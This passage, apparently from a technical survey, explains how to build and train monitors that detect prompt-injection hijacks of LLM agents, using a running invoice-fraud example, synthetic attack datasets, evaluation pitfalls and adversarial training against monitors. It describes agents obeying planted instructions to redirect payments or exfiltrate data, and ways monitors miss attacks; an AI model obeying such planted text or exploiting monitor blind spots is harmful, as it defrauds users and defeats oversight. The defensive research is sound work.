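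If a gap of at least τ separates every attack from every normal trace, a monitor can accept anything closer than τ to a normal example and flag the rest. It never misses an attack, and its false alarms become rarer as examples accumulate. Fang and colleagues also prove a more general result for a bounded input space and a finite list of possible normal distributions. In that setting, detection is learnable exactly when, for each distribution on the list, a single decision rule comes close to the lowest possible error on normal data and on every outlier distribution that may accompany it.

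Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because benchmark data happen to have such convenient properties. Photographs of different subjects in different styles plausibly have a gap between them, but a gap between the traces of hijacked and honest agents is less plausible. The invoice trace differs from an honest one in a few digits of an account number, and the attacker has a strong incentive to keep the difference small. Traces of limited length are finite in number, but this helps little because the guarantee only applies once the learner has seen nearly all the normal ones.

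The theorems concern a learner that sees no attacks, so training on synthetic attacks changes the problem. Synthetic attacks give the monitor information about one region of possible attacks, but elsewhere it still depends on assumptions like those in the table. They also cannot help where legitimate and hijacked traces overlap. For example, when a supplier really has changed banks and the confirmation came by telephone, the legitimate trace can be identical to a hijacked one. The company can tell them apart only by adding the confirmation to the record.

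## Generating attack examples and collecting normal ones

A monitor trained on generated attacks learns to separate them from the normal sessions its builder supplies. Its weaknesses therefore depend partly on how the builder generates the attacks and where the normal sessions come from. Builders have mostly worked on the attacks, but a monitor trained on too few kinds of normal session can flag nearly everything.

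### Damaging a good trace

An easy way to make an abnormal trace is to corrupt an error-free one. Liu and colleagues built their dataset, TrajBench, this way. They started from AgentBank, a public collection of expert traces for tasks such as mathematics, programming and web navigation, and used a model to discard traces with faulty reasoning, which left 34,436 of the 37,625 traces.

Their program then corrupts one step, preferably in the middle of the trace, and a language model continues from there. To cause a task failure, the program puts a flaw into the agent's reasoning or changes the tool or arguments of a call. To cause inefficiency, it inserts a pointless loop or detour. For unwarranted continuation, it may write "task completed" into an observation and have the agent continue anyway.

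No one has to label the traces by hand, because the program that damages a step can also record which one it damaged. The procedure produced 31,742 anomalous traces. Liu and colleagues paired each with its normal original, for a total of 63,484 samples. Human reviewers checked 500 samples and agreed with 96.2% of the class labels and 94.5% of the labeled error locations.

Pairing is useful because both versions have the same task, so a monitor cannot tell them apart by subject, though it may still be able to by length. For *Trajectory Guard*, GPT-5 inserted one to three invalid steps into good traces, and in both published examples the altered version is two steps longer than the original. A monitor could classify some of these correctly by counting steps. Laksh Advani, who developed *Trajectory Guard*, trained it only on good traces, 5,752 in total, but used the altered traces to choose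 its threshold and for part of the test. He acknowledges a risk of circularity.

The inserted steps also serve nobody's purpose. In one example, an agent that is changing a customer's phone contracts starts searching for new applications to download. A hijacker would want the session to look as normal as possible except for the account number. *HINTBench* (2026) uses a similar method with more human control. A model proposes one to three places in a safe trace where something could go wrong and rewrites them. Three annotators then reviewed the 1,147 candidates and accepted or rejected each one. However, the rewritten traces again show the agent's own failures rather than attacks.

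In *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025) put the damage earlier, in the plan an agent writes before it acts. According to the summary in *DRAFT* (2026), their generator, AuraGen, writes harmless plans, injects a risk of a chosen category and difficulty, and filters the results with an automatic reward model. Each plan gets a safe or risky label and a risk type, and some also get an explanation. Huang and colleagues used the approach for Safiron, a guard model that judges a plan before any tool runs.

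*StepGuard* (2026) points out that AuraGen labels whole plans and doesn't model the sequence of actions and observations, so its examples leave out most hijacks. In the invoice example, the attacker's line enters at step 2, when the agent reads the mail. A plan written before step 1 (find the invoice, look up the payee, pay) would have nothing wrong with it.

### Writing a whole hijacked session

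Pinjari and Saint-Germain had a language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, write complete sessions for AgentDrift. For each session, their program chooses one of 50 tasks in the domain (email, banking, web, coding or medical), a fictional user with an employer and a few contacts, and a length. For an attack, it also draws one of six goals, such as stealing data or corrupting the arguments of a tool call. The model follows a written protocol that specifies what kind of session to produce and how to label the steps. It generates the agent's reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and labels in a single call.

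| Class | Traces | What happens | Usual position of the planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| benign | 4,000 | the agent does the task | – |
| full hijack | 3,136 | every step after the planted text serves the attacker | step 3 (2,850 traces) |
| partial hijack | 1,500 | one or two steps serve the attacker, then the agent recovers | step 2 (1,497) |
| delayed hijack | 900 | one hijacked step comes later, between normal ones | step 2 (900) |
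| failed attack | 1,500 | the agent reads the planted text and refuses | step 2 (1,493) |
| hard negative | 1,500 | legitimate content resembles an attack | – |

A validation program checks that each label sequence fits its class and that every tool exists in the domain. It accepted 12,536 of 15,900 candidates. None failed because of its labels, but 84.4% of the rejected ones called a tool that the agent didn't have.

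Most of the rejected candidates were for the banking agent, which can transfer money but has no tool for sending messages. When the model had to write a full hijack of this agent, it usually made the agent forward data by email anyway. The validator rejected 2,160 banking candidates, 1,956 of them for calling one of two mail tools, and the job reached its limit with 256 sessions instead of the intended 720.

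A real attacker would have used the transfer tool. He has a goal and is constrained by the tools this particular agent has, the account he controls, and perhaps a limit above which the company requires a second approval. These constraints shape the attack. The Brandt Paper mail, for example, uses a payment that the employee has already requested and changes only its destination. The model that wrote AgentDrift had no goal and met no resistance, because it also wrote the agent's reaction and the bank's reply.

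The six attack goals had the same problem. Sending something to an outside address should be common in data theft and unusual for most of the other goals, but it occurred in 57% of the attacks labelled as data theft and in 47% to 54% of those in each of the other five groups. The training data therefore contains considerably fewer than six distinct kinds of attack, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain advise against using the goals as classification targets.

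Other generators divide the work among several components. In *AgentDoG* (2026), a planner chooses the tools, the steps and the injection point, and other components then write the user's request and the tools' responses. *JANUS* (2026) has one model act as the agent, step by step, while another simulates the environment. It can also split a harmful request into several user messages with one objective, which is closer to how a patient attacker works. But the AgentDoG planner decides in advance whether the agent will resist, and a reviewer in JANUS keeps only the sessions that match the intended risk, so it would probably discard a simulated attack that took an unexpected turn.

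Staging attacks against a live agent avoids some of this, since the agent's reaction is real and a program can check whether the attack succeeded. AgentDojo works like this, but Abbasi and colleagues found that one version of GPT-4o produced 81.3% of the compromised traces they took from AgentDojo. A monitor trained on those traces would mostly learn how that model behaves when it obeys an attacker. The researchers also had only 392 benign traces, compared with 2,294 compromised ones.

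None of these attackers has information about the monitor or adapts to it. The next section covers training attackers against the monitor.

### Templates and revision loops

A template fixes the pattern of an attack and lets the details vary. Del Rosario (2025) generated 35,026 traces from templates, with the help of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*. The traces cover attacks spread over two to five agents, gradual increases in an agent's privileges, and breaches of data protection rules. They follow OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, and contain times, agent names, tool calls, parameters and status codes.

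The template supplies the label, and generating many traces takes little effort. But 1,000 traces from one template contain the same attack with 1,000 sets of details, so a large dataset may cover few attacks. The recorded fields also leave out the content that the tools returned. A record of the invoice session in this form would show that the agent read an email and sent a payment, but not the line that told it where to send the money.

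In May 2026, Microsoft described a method for generating synthetic attack logs. It takes a technique from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and a description of what the attacker did. One agent writes the log entries that this action should leave on a computer, another evaluates them and a third suggests improvements, and the cycle repeats. Microsoft compared the results with logs from staged attacks and measured recall, the share of expected log entries that the method generated. Recall was much higher with this loop than with prompts alone.

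Logs can score high on recall and still look unrealistic. The language model that matched entries accepted a bare program name in place of the full path, and recall does not penalize invented entries. Microsoft says the logs still differed noticeably from real ones in paths, command-line arguments and service names. A monitor trained on these attacks and on real normal logs could learn to detect the wrong paths. Microsoft also tried reinforcement learning with a penalty for entries that didn't match the original exactly, but concluded that this would need a substantial amount of labelled data.

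A related approach uses a second model to detect signs that data are synthetic. In *Fence* (2026), which generates training data for small guard models, a discriminator is meant to distinguish generated examples from real ones. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) also uses a discriminator to make transcripts more realistic. This helps with differences that the discriminator detects, but the monitor may detect others. It also does little to improve the choice of attacks, because the discriminator would accept a realistic record of a pointless attack.

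### Normal sessions that look like attacks

If every normal session in the training set is routine, a monitor can succeed by flagging anything that mentions an urgent payment. Hard negatives, which are normal sessions that resemble attacks, are meant to prevent this. In one example from AgentDrift, a user asks for a summary of an email thread. The thread includes a request to send a document to the company's own audit address, and the outgoing summary mentions a $5,000 transfer, but all of this is legitimate.

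AgentDrift's hard negatives defeat a simple keyword filter because 97.3% of them contain at least one of 26 suspicious terms, compared with 71.0% of the attacks and 23.9% of the benign traces. But a monitor that flags outside recipients would find them no harder than routine work, since only 9.9% involve an outside recipient, about the same as ordinary benign traces, compared with 53.7% of the attacks. The company in the running example would therefore need many examples of legitimate payments to new accounts, including some where a supplier really has changed banks.

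Hard negatives can also introduce a shortcut. About three quarters of those in AgentDrift mention $5,000 and about three quarters mention an audit address, so a monitor may learn to treat these as signs of safety. Pinjari and Saint-Germain attribute the repetition to the single worked example in each protocol and to the model's tendency to reuse patterns. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a guardrail for agents, has each of 74 open-source models write pairs of similarly worded examples, one risky and one harmless. Using many models should reduce dependence on any one model's patterns, although all of them work from the same definitions of risk.

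The builder also has to include attacks that failed. Without them, the monitor may simply learn to recognise the attacker's text. The labels should distinguish failed attacks from successful ones so that the company can choose whether failed attacks trigger an alarm. It might well want them to, since the same mail could work on another agent.

AgentDrift has 1,500 failed attacks, but a monitor could tell them from hijacks by incidental differences. As the table shows, the planted text is usually at step 2 in a failed attack and at step 3 in a full hijack. A separate call to the model writes the planted text for failed attacks, so its style may also differ. The agent's reasoning is longer when it refuses, averaging 54 words, while a typical thought in the dataset has 79 characters. Real agents may ignore a planted line without mentioning it.

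### A monitor that called nothing benign

Del Rosario's result shows what can happen when normal traces are scarce. He trained an 8-billion-parameter security model on 80,851 examples, made up of his 35,026 synthetic traces and material from 18 public datasets. After two more rounds of training, on 111 and 30 new examples, the model correctly answered 52 of 70 multiple-choice security questions, up from 30 before training.

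He then gave it 30 workflow traces, half of them malicious, and asked it to call each one benign, suspicious or malicious:

| | Called malicious | Called suspicious | Called benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 malicious traces | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 15 benign traces | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The false-alarm rate was 10 in 15, or 67%, and the detection rate was 9 in 15, or 60%. With so few traces, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 38% to 88%. Even a 38% rate would give the company about 38,000 false alarms a month. At the measured rates, it would get 66,600 false alarms and detect 60 hijacks, a precision of 0.09%, which is slightly worse than picking sessions at random.

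Some of the benign traces were ordinary office work. In one, an agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, which the model described as data exfiltration. Del Rosario tried a longer prompt which explained that most business workflows are benign and gave two worked examples, one of them a benign session with the same sequence of query, PDF and email. The results did not change, and the model still didn't call the test trace benign.

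He attributes the failure to training data that he estimates were 90% attack-focused. The estimate looks high, because his list includes 19,059 items about helpfulness and factual accuracy, or 24% of the total. But those items aren't workflow traces either, so he is probably right that the data included too few examples of normal agent work.

The proportion of attacks in the training data is a separate issue from the variety of normal sessions. As derived earlier, the odds that an ideal monitor gives a session are its likelihood ratio multiplied by s/(1 − s), where s is the share of attacks in the training data. If s is 90%, this factor is 9. In the earlier example with four kinds of session, those without any payment had the lowest likelihood ratio, 0.13. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 1.14, or f = 0.53, so an ideal monitor with its threshold at 0.5 would flag every session. If s is 10%,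 the factor is 1/9 and the same threshold flags only the two most suspicious kinds.

The order of the four kinds is the same in both cases, so an operator who has the score can correct for the proportion by moving the threshold. This would not have helped Del Rosario's model, because its AUROC on the 30 traces is 0.47, no better than chance, if "malicious" counts as a higher score than "suspicious" and ties count half. Too many attacks in the training data would explain why the model raised so many alarms, but not why its alarms were unrelated to which traces were attacks.

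Del Rosario did not train a balanced version for comparison, so other causes remain possible. In its last round, the model trained for 500 steps on 30 adversarial examples, so at the stated batch size of eight it saw each one more than 130 times. He proposes retraining on 80,000 benign and 80,000 malicious traces, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 30% to 50%. That rate would still be far too high for the company. The company also needs a wide range of normal sessions, as well as a large number of them.

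### Finding unusual legitimate sessions

A company has plenty of normal sessions, but a random sample consists mostly of the same few routines. Gelman and Bergeron (2025), in *Sophos AI at Black Hat USA ’25*, found anomaly detection useful for this problem. They work on command lines, the text instructions that people and programs give to a computer, and had up to 50 million different ones a day. Traditional labelling favoured simple, frequent commands, so their classifier mistook complicated legitimate ones for attacks.

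They ran three standard anomaly detectors over the data for January 2025, removed near-duplicates from the results, and had OpenAI's o3-mini label each remaining command as benign or malicious. Analysts checked a week of the labels and found that almost everything the model called benign really was. Gelman and Bergeron added these unusual benign commands to the training data and measured the area under the curve (AUROC):

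| Training data | Commands labelled by experts | Commands from the next three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| labels from several sources | 0.6138 | 0.9979 |
| plus unusual benign commands, all data | 0.8935 | 0.9990 |
| plus unusual benign commands, daily samples | 0.8063 | 0.9988 |
| labels from simple rules | 0.7072 | 0.9988 |
| plus unusual benign commands, all data | 0.7689 | 0.9990 |
| plus unusual benign commands, daily samples | 0.7077 | 0.9995 |

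The expert-labelled set came largely from incident investigations and closely resembled what deployed models had encountered. When the baselines used only daily samples, the improvement on this set was large for the one with labels from several sources but almost nil for the one with labels from simple rules. This problem would not have shown up on the other test, where every version scored nearly 1.

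The mail and payment company could do the same with its alarms. Once someone has removed the 80 real hijacks each month, the 999 false alarms are worth adding to the training set because they are the legitimate sessions that are hardest for the monitor to classify.

A language model may not be able to do this sorting alone. Pinjari and Saint-Germain asked the model that had written AgentDrift to review every session, and it rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, often because they contained "suspicious content". This does not contradict the Sophos result, because Gelman and Bergeron report how often a benign label was correct, not how many benign commands the model wrongly rejected. A model that rejects sessions very readily can be right about the ones it labels benign and still discard those the builder most needs.

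### Checks before training

Network security researchers have faced questions about generated data before. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested intrusion detectors funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency, using background traffic and attacks that the laboratory had generated. Haines, Rossey and Lippmann, in *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*, described both as realistic. McHugh, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, objected in 2000 that the evaluators had published relatively little about how they validated the data, and that some of their methods might have biased the results.

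Mahoney and Chan then compared the 1999 data with traffic from a real university server in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data for Network Anomaly Detection* (2003). They found artefacts of the simulation that a detector could use to recognise attacks. When they mixed real traffic into the data, the detectors they tested found fewer attacks.

The company would repeat the mistake if it staged its attacks in a test mailbox and took its normal sessions from the logs. Any feature found only in the test mailbox would then indicate an attack in the training data. The company should also run normal tasks in the test mailbox, so that both classes include sessions from it. AgentDrift avoids the problem by having one model write all the classes, but this makes its normal sessions synthetic too.

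**Labels.** People have to read a sample of sessions to check the labels. Pinjari and Saint-Germain discarded an early version of their protocol after finding that fewer than one in ten attacked sessions had correct labels. For the final version, they read 1,200 sessions and found that 99.6% were labelled correctly, which means about five errors. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 0.1% to 1%. The upper end would matter to the company because, if 1% of the sessions labelled legitimate were really hijacks, a perfect monitor would appear to have a 1% false-alarm rate.

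Automatic filters need the same scrutiny. If Pinjari and Saint-Germain had kept only the sessions their model approved, they would have been left with six hard negatives and 13 of their 900 delayed hijacks. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* warns more generally that a filter looking for the same things as the monitor will probably miss the same attacks. If the filter removes the attacks it fails to recognise, the monitor never trains on them.

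Checking only for identical texts misses near-duplicates. In AgentDrift, 99.7% of the observations with planted instructions are unique, yet 28.9% of them name an address at the same fictitious domain. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) rejects any synthetic reasoning text that shares more than 30% of its 8-grams (runs of eight consecutive words or tokens) with another. Gelman and Bergeron instead compared numerical representations of the commands, which also catches paraphrases.

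Near-duplicates do the most harm when they are split between the training and test sets, because the monitor can then score well by memorizing training examples. Tasks that appear in both sets cause the same problem. In AgentDrift's original split, every task appears in the training, validation and test data, so the test measures how well a monitor does on new sessions of familiar tasks. Abbasi and colleagues also use a newer split in which the tasks don't overlap.

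**Simple baselines.** Before training the real monitor, the builder should try models that are too simple to understand an attack. A bag-of-words model counts how often each word occurs and ignores the order. It can't tell whether the agent paid the account on file or the one in the email, so if it separates the classes almost perfectly, they can be told apart by vocabulary alone. Pinjari and Saint-Germain used an even simpler model, a regression on six counted features such as the number of steps and outside recipients, and it caught 55.4% of the attacks. The section on testing covers how well the classes can be separated using the full text.

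They also tried a lookup table, with more alarming results. The table finds a session's user details in the training set and predicts that user's most common class. It was right for 86.1% of the test sessions, while always guessing the larger class would be right for 55.8%. Jobs for different classes had started at the same time, before a shared list of fictional users existed, so many of them created their own, and most users in four of the five domains occur in only one class. In those four domains, the table was right for 93% to 98% of the test sessions.

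Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend either replacing names and addresses with placeholders that preserve the relationships, such as "a contact" or "an outside address", or excluding the test set's users from training. Another useful baseline for a company that mixes synthetic and recorded sessions is a classifier trained to tell its synthetic normal sessions from its real ones. Both kinds are legitimate, so any feature that separates them comes from the way the company made the data, and the monitor should not be able to rely on it.

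## Training the monitor

Once the attacks and normal sessions are ready, the builder has to choose the monitor's inputs and its training objective. The inputs limit which attacks the monitor can detect, and in the experiments below they mattered more than most choices of model. The objective determines what the monitor's score means.

### Tool names, content or activations

The hijacked invoice session has the same calls as a normal one, so its metadata (tool names, counts and lengths) contains little evidence of the hijack. But metadata is compact, and a company can store it without keeping anyone's private mail.

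*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured how much this restriction hurts performance. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. It provides 605 benign sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. Of the attacks, 7.2% change the arguments of a tool call, 11.1% falsify what a tool returns and 81.9% do both.

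The metadata version of the monitor receives each tool's name, a hash of the arguments (a number computed from them) and the length of the reply. The content version uses sentence embeddings instead. A small language model turns each text into a list of 384 numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each call has one embedding for the first 512 characters of its arguments and one for the first 512 characters of the reply.

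Zavrak linked the calls of each session into a graph, joining consecutive calls as well as calls where one repeats part of another's reply. Graph neural networks then passed information along the links before scoring the session. Simpler models received only the mean and maximum of each embedding value over the session, which discards the order of the calls. No task occurred in both the training and the test data, and the scores are averages of three runs:

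| What the monitor reads | Model | AUROC on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| metadata | graph network | 0.640 |
| content | graph networks of three types | 0.891 to 0.917 |
| content, pooled over the session | neural network without a graph | 0.896 |
| content, pooled over the session | logistic regression | 0.917 |
| content, pooled over the session | random forest (200 decision trees) | 0.974 |
| content, pooled over the session | XGBoost (200 rounds of adding trees) | 0.975 |

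Content made a large difference, while the graph made almost none. The best models in the table have no information about the order of the agent's calls.

Metadata scores can be misleadingly high when the same tasks appear in both the training and test sets. When Zavrak split the sessions at random, which allowed this overlap, the metadata score rose from 0.640 to 0.898. Different tasks use different tools, so a model can identify a task by its tools and predict the label that its sessions had in training. Dropout on the tool inputs, which hides some of them at random during training, is meant to discourage this. The same network's content score also rose, from 0.891 to 0.992.

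Even with an AUROC of 0.975, XGBoost would produce many false alarms. At its default threshold, it detected 92.7% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 7.1% of the benign sessions. At those rates, the company would catch 93 hijacks a month and have to read about 7,100 false alarms, a precision of 1.3%.

The average also doesn't show how much detection varied by type of attack. In one run, a graph network detected 86.9% of the attacks that changed both arguments and replies, but only 21 of the 57 (36.8%) that changed arguments alone. The wrong account number in the invoice example is most like this second type. An embedding that captures the meaning of a text is unlikely to distinguish an account ending in 7752 from one ending in 0313. The builder could manually add a feature for this, such as whether the account in the payment call matches the one on file.

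All the attacked sessions also come from a single agent model, glm-4-flash, while the benign ones come from eight models, so the embedding results may partly reflect that model's style. Zavrak found that metadata could not identify the model, but had too few benign glm-4-flash sessions to test whether embeddings could. On a second dataset, ATBench, which has 2,084 tools and mostly very short sessions, the best AUROC was only 0.784.

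A company that runs the agent's language model itself has a third option. While the model processes text, it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations, and a monitor can read those. The simplest such monitor is a linear probe, which calculates

p = σ(w·ψ + b),

where ψ contains the activations, training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of one). A separate monitor with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. The probe is so cheap because the agent has already computed the activations. A company that rents its model through a provider's interface usually cannot read them.

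### Learning from normal sessions alone

The oldest objectives use no attacks. In reconstruction, one part of a network, e, compresses a trace x into a few numbers and another part, g, tries to rebuild it. Training minimises the average error over n normal traces,

(1/n) Σ ‖xᵢ − g(e(xᵢ))‖²,

and the error on a new trace serves as its anomaly score. The network has room only for what normal traces have in common, so it should rebuild unusual ones badly. The score estimates the distance from whatever the network can rebuild, which is not quite the same as being improbable. A very simple trace may be easy to rebuild even if no legitimate session looks like it.

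A one-class objective instead pulls normal traces towards a fixed point c by minimising

(1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖²,

where φ is the network. The distance from c is the score, and a threshold on it encloses a region that contains most normal traces. If nothing prevents it, the network can reach a perfect loss by sending every trace to c, including the attacks.

For *Trajectory Guard*, Laksh Advani tested several standard methods of this family on the average of each trace's step embeddings. He reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the normal data, scored 0.55. An isolation forest, which measures how few random cuts it takes to separate a point from the rest, scored 0.53. Both scored lower than a monitor that flagged every trace, which would have scored 0.63 because 836 of the 1,836 test traces were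 altered. A variational autoencoder, a reconstruction method, scored 0.69 but detected only 57% of the altered traces.

Advani blames the averaging, which hides one odd step among normal ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because the tree ensembles in the previous table did very well with pooled embeddings, although on other data and with the maximum as well as the mean. The ensembles were trained on labelled attacks, so they could learn which of the many numbers in an embedding mattered, whereas a one-class method has to treat every kind of unusualness alike.

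Advani's own model adds a second source of information, the user's task. One network turns the task into a vector t and another turns the trace into a vector v. Training minimises

max(0, ‖t − v‖ − ‖t − v′‖ + 1) + ½ · (reconstruction error),

where v′ is the vector of a trace that belongs to another task. The first term is zero once the task is closer to its own trace than to the other one by a margin of 1. The mismatched pair acts as a synthetic anomaly that costs nothing to make, because both halves are legitimate. With the first term alone the model scored an F1 of 0.82, with reconstruction alone 0.75, and with both 0.92.

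On the synthetic test data, the *Trajectory Guard* monitor's precision of 0.94 and detection rate of 91% imply a false-alarm rate of roughly 5%. It did worse on long traces, with an F1 of 0.87 for those of eleven or more steps compared with 0.96 for those of two to five. It also flagged 86% of the attacks in RAS-Eval, which was not used in training, but *Trajectory Guard* gives no false-alarm rate for that benchmark, and a monitor that flagged everything would have detected 100%. The invoice hijack would be difficult for this design to detect because the employee did ask the agent to pay an invoice.

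Zavrak found that pretraining a network on benign sessions rarely helped when it was then trained on labelled attacks. In pretraining, the network learned to match two altered copies of the same session. With a tenth of the labels, the pretrained network reached an AUROC of 0.686 on RAS-Eval, compared with 0.800 for a network trained from scratch. With all the labels, the scores were 0.939 and 0.944. Pretraining helped only on ATBench with 1% of the labels, where both networks were close to chance.

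### Separating normal traces from a reference sample

In *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (2005), Steinwart, Hush and Scovel showed how a builder can find improbable traces with an ordinary classifier. The builder picks a known reference distribution, such as one that makes all possible traces equally likely, draws a sample from it and labels the sample "anomaly". The rest of the training data is normal.

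If the reference sample makes up a share s of the data, the derivation in the section on classical theory applies, with u in place of the attack generator's distribution q. The ideal classifier satisfies

f(x) / (1 − f(x)) = [s / (1 − s)] · u(x)/p₀(x).

It flags x when f(x) is at least ½, which is the same as

p₀(x)/u(x) ≤ ρ, where ρ = s / (1 − s).

When u is uniform, these are the traces whose normal density is at or below a fixed level, which the builder sets by choosing s. Mathematicians call the region inside the boundary a density level set. Steinwart and colleagues also proved that the classifier's region approaches the correct one exactly when its classification error approaches the lowest possible error. A builder can therefore compare two monitors by their errors on fresh normal and reference traces, without any attack traces.

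In the earlier example, the four kinds of session make up 0.2%, 0.8%, 20% and 79% of legitimate work. A uniform reference sample gives each kind 25%, so the ratios p₀/u are 0.008, 0.032, 0.8 and 3.16. With one reference trace for every 20 normal ones, ρ is 0.05, and the classifier flags the first two kinds because their ratios are below ρ. It catches 70% of the hijacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, as the likelihood-ratio test did with full knowledge of the attacks. It succeeds here because the hijackers happen to do things that are rare in legitimate work.

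A uniform reference sample is much less useful for realistic traces. Ten features with ten possible values each allow 10 billion combinations, and 100,000 reference traces would cover at most one in 100,000 of them. Almost none would fall near a normal session, where the classifier has to draw its boundary. Uniformly sampled text would be gibberish, so the classifier would learn to recognise gibberish.

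Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, uses realistic outliers instead. They took large collections of real images or texts unrelated to the task. For a classifier that sorts normal inputs into K classes, the loss is

−log p(y | x) − (λ/K) Σₖ log p(k | x′),

where x is a normal input of class y and x′ is an outlier. The second term is smallest when the classifier gives all K classes the same probability for x′, so its lack of confidence can serve as an anomaly score. The outliers in the tests came from other collections than those in training, and detection generally improved anyway. For the company, the counterpart would be traces from unrelated agents. They could teach a monitor what is unfamiliar, but not what is an attack.

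A builder can also mix reference traces with generated attacks. If a share m of the examples labelled as anomalies comes from the reference sample, the classifier learns

[(1 − m)·q(x) + m·u(x)] / p₀(x).

Suppose that 0.1% of legitimate sessions forward a whole mail folder to an outsider, and that the generator never produced such an attack. A classifier trained only on the generated attacks gives these sessions the lowest possible score, because q is zero for them. If 10% of the anomaly examples come from a reference sample spread evenly over five kinds of session, including this one, the ratio is 0.1 × 20% / 0.1%, or 20. These sessions then rank just below payments to a new payee, and flagging all of them would add about 100 false alarms a month. Adding the reference sample helps detect a kind of attack the generator missed only if the sample includes sessions of that kind and they are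 rare in normal use.

### Labelled attacks and written verdicts

In supervised classification, the monitor learns the ratio q/p₀ of generated attacks to normal traces, as derived earlier, so this method is the natural choice when real attacks resemble the generated ones. But the labels usually apply to whole sessions, which makes them a poor fit for a monitor that has to decide mid-session, before the payment goes out.

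Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, met this problem with a classifier that reads a chatbot's answer while the chatbot is writing it. They add up the loss at every token,

Σₜ ℓ(y, p(y = 1 | x₁, …, xₜ)),

where y is the label of the finished text. (A further term keeps the classifier's model good at predicting text.) The ideal output after each token is the probability that the whole text will turn out to be harmful.

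Cunningham and colleagues point out a drawback. Suppose that a harmful and a harmless text begin in the same harmless way. This loss pushes the prediction for the shared beginning to 50%, although nothing bad has happened yet. They therefore average the probe's raw outputs over 16 tokens and weight the loss at each position by

wₜ = exp(zₜ/T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/T),

where zₜ is the averaged output and T controls how strongly the largest outputs dominate. With outputs of −4, −4 and 2 and T = 1, the last position gets 99.5% of the weight. The probe can then treat the opening of a harmful text as harmless at almost no cost. In a harmless text, any confident alarm gets nearly all the weight, which is appropriate because a single alarm stops the answer. Both changes made the probe more robust, and together they worked best. A monitor for tool calls could use the same weighting, with steps in place of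 tokens.

A language model can also write its verdict. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to read a trace and output "Normal" or "Anomaly" together with the first faulty step. Their monitor, TrajAD, minimises the usual loss for text,

−Σₜ log P(yₜ | trace, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where the yₜ are the tokens of the correct report. For the verdict itself this is ordinary classification, and the probability that the model gives to "Anomaly" could serve as a score. The method has the advantage of teaching the location at the same time. It also adjusts only 1.8% of the parameters, and one graphics processor was enough.

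| Model | F1 | Faulty step located correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untuned | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| TrajAD (4B), all training data | 81.8% | 53.8% |
| TrajAD (4B), 50,000 samples | 85.3% | 61.0% |

A predicted error location counts as correct only if the model also describes roughly the right error. Liu and colleagues added this condition after models that guessed a step number scored around 71.5%. Size didn't help, since a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters reached an F1 of only 79.0%. It is less clear why TrajAD did better with 50,000 samples than with the full set.

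The test data contained equal numbers of normal and damaged traces, and the version trained on all the data misclassified about one trace in six. If its error rate were the same on the company's legitimate sessions, it would raise about 17,000 false alarms a month.

To test the model on unfamiliar work, Liu and colleagues trained it without one of their five domains, which consisted of tasks in a simulated physical environment. Its F1 on those tasks was 83.1%, almost the same as with full training (83.8%) and well above the untuned model's 70.9%. Its score for locating anomalies fell more, from 52.5% to 38.3%. The same program had damaged the traces in all five domains in the same three ways, and none of the anomalies was an attack. The result is therefore evidence that the model can handle new tasks, but not that it can detect new kinds of anomaly.

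### Searching for the worst attack

All the objectives so far take the abnormal examples as given. Adversarial training lets them change in response to the monitor. With normal traces x, stored attacks a and a monitor f with adjustable parameters φ, it solves

min over φ of { E[ℓ(f_φ(x), normal)] + β · E[max over a′ in A(a) of ℓ(f_φ(a′), attack)] }.

A(a) is the set of variants of attack a that still achieve the attacker's goal, and β sets how much missed attacks count compared with false alarms. Training alternates between the two parts of the problem.

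In the inner search, the builder holds the monitor fixed and looks for the variant that the monitor gets most wrong. This is fairly easy for images because brightness values change continuously. The program can calculate which way to move each value to raise the loss, take a small step, and then trim any value whose total change exceeds a set limit. A few repetitions are usually enough.

Text consists of discrete tokens, with no intermediate values between them. A passage of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10⁹⁰ possible versions, too many to test them all, so the program can only try promising replacements. When it changes a tool call, the tool must still accept the arguments, later replies must fit the changed call, and the money must still reach the attacker. The builder can often check these conditions only by rerunning the agent for each candidate, which is slow. A search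 that ignores these conditions produces attacks that would fail in practice, and training the monitor on them wastes effort.

In the outer update, the builder keeps the attacks fixed and adjusts φ by gradient descent on the variants from the search and normal traces. If the search found the worst variants, this step reduces the worst-case loss. If the search stopped early, the monitor improves only against variants that a weak search can find, and the training loss understates the worst-case loss. After the update, the old variants are no longer the worst ones, so the builder starts another round.

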